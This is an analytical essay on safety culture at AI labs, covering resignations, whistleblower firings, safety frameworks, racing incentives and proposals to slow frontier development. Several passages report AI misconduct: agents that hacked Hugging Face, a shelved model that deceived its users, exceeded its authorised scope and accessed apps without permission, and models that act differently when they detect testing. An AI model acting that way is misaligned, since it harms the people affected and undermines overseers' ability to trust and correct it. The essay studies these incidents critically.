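Complaints about OpenAI's culture go back well before the summer of 2026. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote in a public post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark repeated in a news article reproduced on the website techyes. He also said that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it a fifth of what the company had secured at the time of the promise. This complaint is more useful than the general one because a company can check a budget and, if it wishes, publish it. In the same news article, an anonymous employee says that staff planned a product's launch party before they knew whether the product was safe.

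Other former employees raised different concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to a company post about its approach to safety. Fortune (2025) reported his argument that the post favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The on-call staff made a similar choice in June 2026 when they had doubts about the hacking test but let it continue.

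David Robinson's criticism carries particular weight because he wrote much of OpenAI's official account of its own safety. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company and explained why in The Atlantic. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework (its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they require), according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him calling his colleagues smart and hard-working but saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the necessary care. He attributed the summer's mistakes to how quickly and flexibly people worked.

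Robinson wanted labs to operate like nuclear plants or airlines, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's error "does not open a door to disaster". The comparison supports a slower pace and independent safeguards, but it has limits. Nuclear operators run a design that engineers already understand, and they keep it within known bounds. A lab tries to make each model do things that no earlier model could, so its staff cannot write down all the bounds in advance. Robinson complained that the industry had not even defined alignment, the goal of making AI respect human values. Nuclear operators also answer to regulators who can close a plant, so they have never had to rely on safety culture alone.

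Constantin reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg in reply that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The promised controls are relevant to the break-in, but most of the reply does not address Robinson's complaint about the pace of launches.

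A better answer came a few days earlier, on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether a model stays within the scope its user has authorised and whether it truthfully reports what it has done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

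This is real evidence that people at OpenAI could stop a launch and that they used tests a model could fail, but it is weaker evidence of a general change in culture. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it gave up an upgrade but still had a leading product to sell. It was also under unusual scrutiny. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in August over the Hugging Face breach, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and another accident would have been very expensive. Most importantly, a check before release can't prevent harm a model does earlier, and the model that did most of the hacking in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

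OpenAI would learn less from a model passing such a test than from one failing it, because a model that hid its deception well could also pass. Robinson warned that models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them and might behave differently in use.

### Secrecy and the freedom to report

On 1 October, between the cancelled launch and Robinson's essay, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and told CBS News that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled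 sensitive information*).

The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. One said he had been told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Another took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the letter. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few specifics, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the three shared.

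A lab has good reason to guard details that could help an attacker, such as an unpatched flaw or how it protects a model's weights, and Shevlane and Dafoe's argument for caution about publishing applies here too. But someone who reports a danger usually has to describe it, and a convincing description often includes information the lab wants to protect. Dismissal is a severe penalty, and colleagues who do not know exactly what led to it are likely to avoid anything similar. The researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them.

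In 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, one of whom worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. In May, Vox revealed that the company had required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the story appeared. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking labs to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

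California granted part of this in SB 53, a law enacted in September 2025. It forbids large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly update anyone who uses it. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power to act, but not reports to a non-profit such as METR or to a newspaper.

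Aviation eases the conflict through confidential reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. An equivalent for AI would need staff whom labs trusted with their secrets, which is a harder requirement than NASA faces in handling reports of errors such as a missed altitude.

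### What outsiders can observe

Outside organisations have begun to grade labs on safety, largely by what they publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade seven companies for its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. The institute found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, because employees can hold a company to a policy it has published. But no one could have predicted from the policy how OpenAI would treat three safety researchers a year later, or whether on-call staff would stop a test.

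The European Union has tried to influence lab culture directly through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but labs can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture" among those who manage the most serious risks. The code lists possible indicators of this, such as whether staff can challenge decisions, whether risk assessors have enough independence, and whether managers act on internal reports. It also suggests anonymous surveys on whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns, and it protects workers who inform the authorities.

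Such a survey resembles what Beus and colleagues analysed, so it may have some predictive value. It would also include staff who have no reason to resign or write for a magazine, and whose views the public otherwise rarely hears. But a lab can easily comply in form only. The indicators are examples, so a lab need not adopt any particular one, and managers who know that a regulator will read the survey have a reason to coax good answers from their staff. Signatories send their documentation to the EU's AI Office, so the public has to rely on whatever summaries the signatories release.

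Outsiders can see a lab's policies, its launches and cancellations, and what former employees choose to disclose, but they usually can't see which warnings managers dismissed, how often staff kept quiet, or what a team asked for and did not get. Even basic facts can be disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but the arrangement it described was much like the one the newspaper had reported.

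METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident went further than any rating. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth and reviewed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they found gaps. Yet METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers only the agents' conduct. OpenAI and METR had agreed to exclude the questions that matter most for safety culture, which were how effective the safeguards were, how good OpenAI's own investigation was and how it planned to fix the problems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR could say whether anything important was missing.

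In July METR had set out what a full investigation would need, including the ability to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In this case it interviewed staff but could not run the main model, and its investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. METR took no payment, but it depends on labs for access. It acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls in drafting, although it stood by its conclusions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not depend on invitations, because it keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant.

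## Competition between labs and the influence of their staff

Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to test a new model carefully or rush it out. The numbers in this invented example stand for how well each lab does overall, with Lab A's result first.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A lab gets 4 instead of 3 by rushing if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival rushes. Since each lab does better by rushing whatever the other does, both rush, even though both would rather be careful together.

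A norm can change this through sanctions. If other people detect rushing with probability *p* and impose a penalty *s*, rushing alone is worth 4 − *ps* on average, and taking care is the better choice when *ps* is greater than 1. With an even chance of detection, the penalty must be greater than 2. If the reward for rushing alone rises to 8, perhaps because the winner could use its model to automate AI research and pull far ahead, mutual care holds only when *ps* is greater than 5. The penalty must then be greater than 10 at the same chance of detection. A norm that worked when the reward was small can therefore fail when the reward grows, even if everyone at both labs cares about safety as much as before.

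Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, analyse the general form of this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They think largely the same conditions favour cooperation between labs as Dafoe listed for states, such as trust and little to gain from cheating. They also expect labs to cooperate more readily the more it would hurt them if they all rushed.

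In the example, trust alone doesn't change a lab's best choice, because rushing brings a higher reward even against a rival that is certain to be careful. Trust starts to matter once the reward for rushing alone is lower than the reward for mutual care. For instance, if customers avoided reckless labs and the reward for rushing alone fell to 2.5, a lab would do best to be careful whenever it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to be careful too.

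Drug companies also want to be first, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for them. Industry bodies can help, but they seem to need the same backing. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme, possibly because a government regulator backs it. The analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which may not hold if latecomers can copy cheaply.

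### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The evaluators now known as METR had been promoting the idea to labs. Anthropic's promises were conditional. For example, if a model became able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, and it would pause development if the safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which competitors would adopt similar policies and governments would eventually turn them into law.

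Much of this happened. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish frameworks, and signatories to the EU's code of practice agree to do the same.

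In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the promise to pause. The new version (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

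Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, looked impossible for any company alone.

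Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards. The promise no longer covers a close race against a careless rival, in which the careful lab in the example gets 1. Conditional promises can still support mutual care if rivals make matching ones and can see whether everyone is keeping them. But Anthropic judges the evidence itself, and it expects to often lack enough information.

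GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers nevertheless thought that the company had broken its word, and some concluded that labs' safety commitments were worthless. By Anthropic's own account, the existing safeguards had not been an unreasonable burden. The promise to pause might have become a very heavy one. The company withdrew that promise before it had to choose whether to keep it, which was at least more honest than maintaining a promise it expected to break.

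California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. A lab under pressure can therefore avoid a fine by changing a commitment before breaking it. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its policy by July.

### Adopting a document and changing conduct

Companies can sign a commitment without doing anything differently. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities and protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no items and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them.

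OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. The average was 53 per cent, and Apple, which had signed last, scored 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the scores it reports for individual companies work out at 17.)

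These scores measure disclosure. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would have scored zero for weight security, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Companies that made no images or audio passed by default on the items about labelling them. The study also had no baseline from before the commitments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies, but the forum may have attracted companies that already did more.

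A change in a product is better evidence. Anthropic says its framework pushed it to build filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, which it activated with other safeguards in May 2025, and that some competitors have introduced similar filters. Outsiders can partly check this by trying to get past the filters. But the competitors may have had their own reasons for adding them, such as fear of lawsuits, so the filters are stronger evidence of a change in conduct than of the norm's influence.

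### Project Maven

A lab's staff can raise both *p* and *s*, because they see shortcuts that outsiders miss and because they are expensive to replace. The best-known case is from 2018, when Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and within a week it published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

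The protest also changed Google's business decisions. That October the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the security certifications. The employees kept Google out of later work on Project Maven, but the project continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

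Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika announced the new principles, describing a global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Staff had also lost some leverage since 2018. Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 and dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had stopped observing similar limits and opened their models to American defence users, so staff who objected had fewer other labs to move to.

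### Staying or leaving

By 2026 some staff were objecting to the labs' main business. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. On 7 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his judgement that "Neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt bound to win the race because they believed no competitor would be as careful.

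Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he was joining METR because he doubted that there would be the political will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies could see what they were doing. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further and urged everyone who puts safety first to leave the leading labs. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026) argues that the labs' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their aim of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio was also recruiting readers for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, which had just secured more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

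Other people spoke out and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that employees worried more the more senior they were.

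The argument for leaving depends on what the lab loses. Benton describes his former colleagues' fear that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. That concern applies more to some jobs than others. Losing someone like Coxon slows model training a little unless the lab finds an equally good replacement, but after losing a safety researcher, the lab may release the same model just as soon with one less check. Bengio therefore needs to show that safety work inside labs mostly serves to sell products. That is a fair description of some of it, but not of the tests that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

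People who stay at a lab assume that access gives them influence. Bengio concedes that they have far more information and resources than the public. But they may use these to improve their own piece of work without affecting the pace of development. Coxon described to Time an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues, who accepted the race and tried to do their own jobs safely. David Robinson wrote OpenAI's safety reports and still left in October because he thought the company moved too fast.

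Staff also have reasons to overrate the case for staying. Bengio notes that each American company believes it must develop the technology before the others because only it will use it morally, but at most one of them can be right. Employees who own shares also stand to gain a great deal, since Anthropic, according to Nolan, was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

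Staff who speak out while still employed avoid some of these problems, if their employer allows it. In its policy, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn, whatever the reason, probably made its staff more cautious.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints have more influence when the people making them could leave, but that an organisation may decline faster if its most vocal critics leave first. Project Maven fits this well, since thousands of people complained, a few resigned, and managers had to wonder how many more would follow. If several hundred of the July signatories jointly threatened to stop work unless their labs met a specific demand, that would probably achieve more than scattered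 resignations.

It is unclear from the events of 2026 how much influence staff have. Nolan reports that, partly in response to the July letter, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. But on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

### Slowing down together

On 12 September, five days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs to improve their models more slowly. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was necessary because AI was increasingly building its own successors, and because he feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

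His plan has three steps. First, each lab would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

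Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leader has an interest in a rule that keeps companies in their current positions. That interest does not explain why Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea, but a company that is behind may welcome time to catch up, and endorsing a principle commits it to little.

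Slowing down is hard to verify because most of the relevant work happens before release. On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model to develop better protections, and Amodei said he might extend it in January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Outsiders can see that a model has not launched, but not whether the lab is using it to build the next one. Evaluators working inside the lab might be able to tell, which would raise *p* in the example, provided that they could publish their findings and the lab could not easily replace them.

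*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. Caution may harm labs less than they fear, but investors may equally have concluded that a model worth holding back must be very powerful.

Labs also have to agree on what they are limiting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and is easy to game. Labs could stay within such a limit and still get more capable models by putting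 more effort into other kinds of training.

Evaluators can detect a violation, but a voluntary plan has no fixed penalty for one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore proposes legislation that would require audits and embedded evaluators and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei still believes competition can make labs safer. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Staff could plausibly spread norms this way, but he gives no figures, and it should work better for practices that are easy to copy than for giving up a lead.

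Competition law makes a joint slowdown risky. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Labs may each decide independently to slow down, but an agreement between them to improve their products more slowly is open to challenge. By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

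The labs cannot defend going slower simply by arguing that it is safer. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids led to dangerous buildings. The court ruled against the society and would not accept a defence that competition itself was harmful. Courts are generally more tolerant of shared safety standards, so labs could defend that part of Amodei's plan more easily than a limit on the rate of progress.

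Benton also thinks labs need legal protection before they can jointly restrain themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss the pace of development could also discuss prices or ways to hold back smaller rivals.

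One model for supervised cooperation is the US Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies in 2020. Officials have to attend the meetings. Nobody has tested whether an agreement to slow AI would qualify, and Congress wrote the act mainly to help companies produce more.
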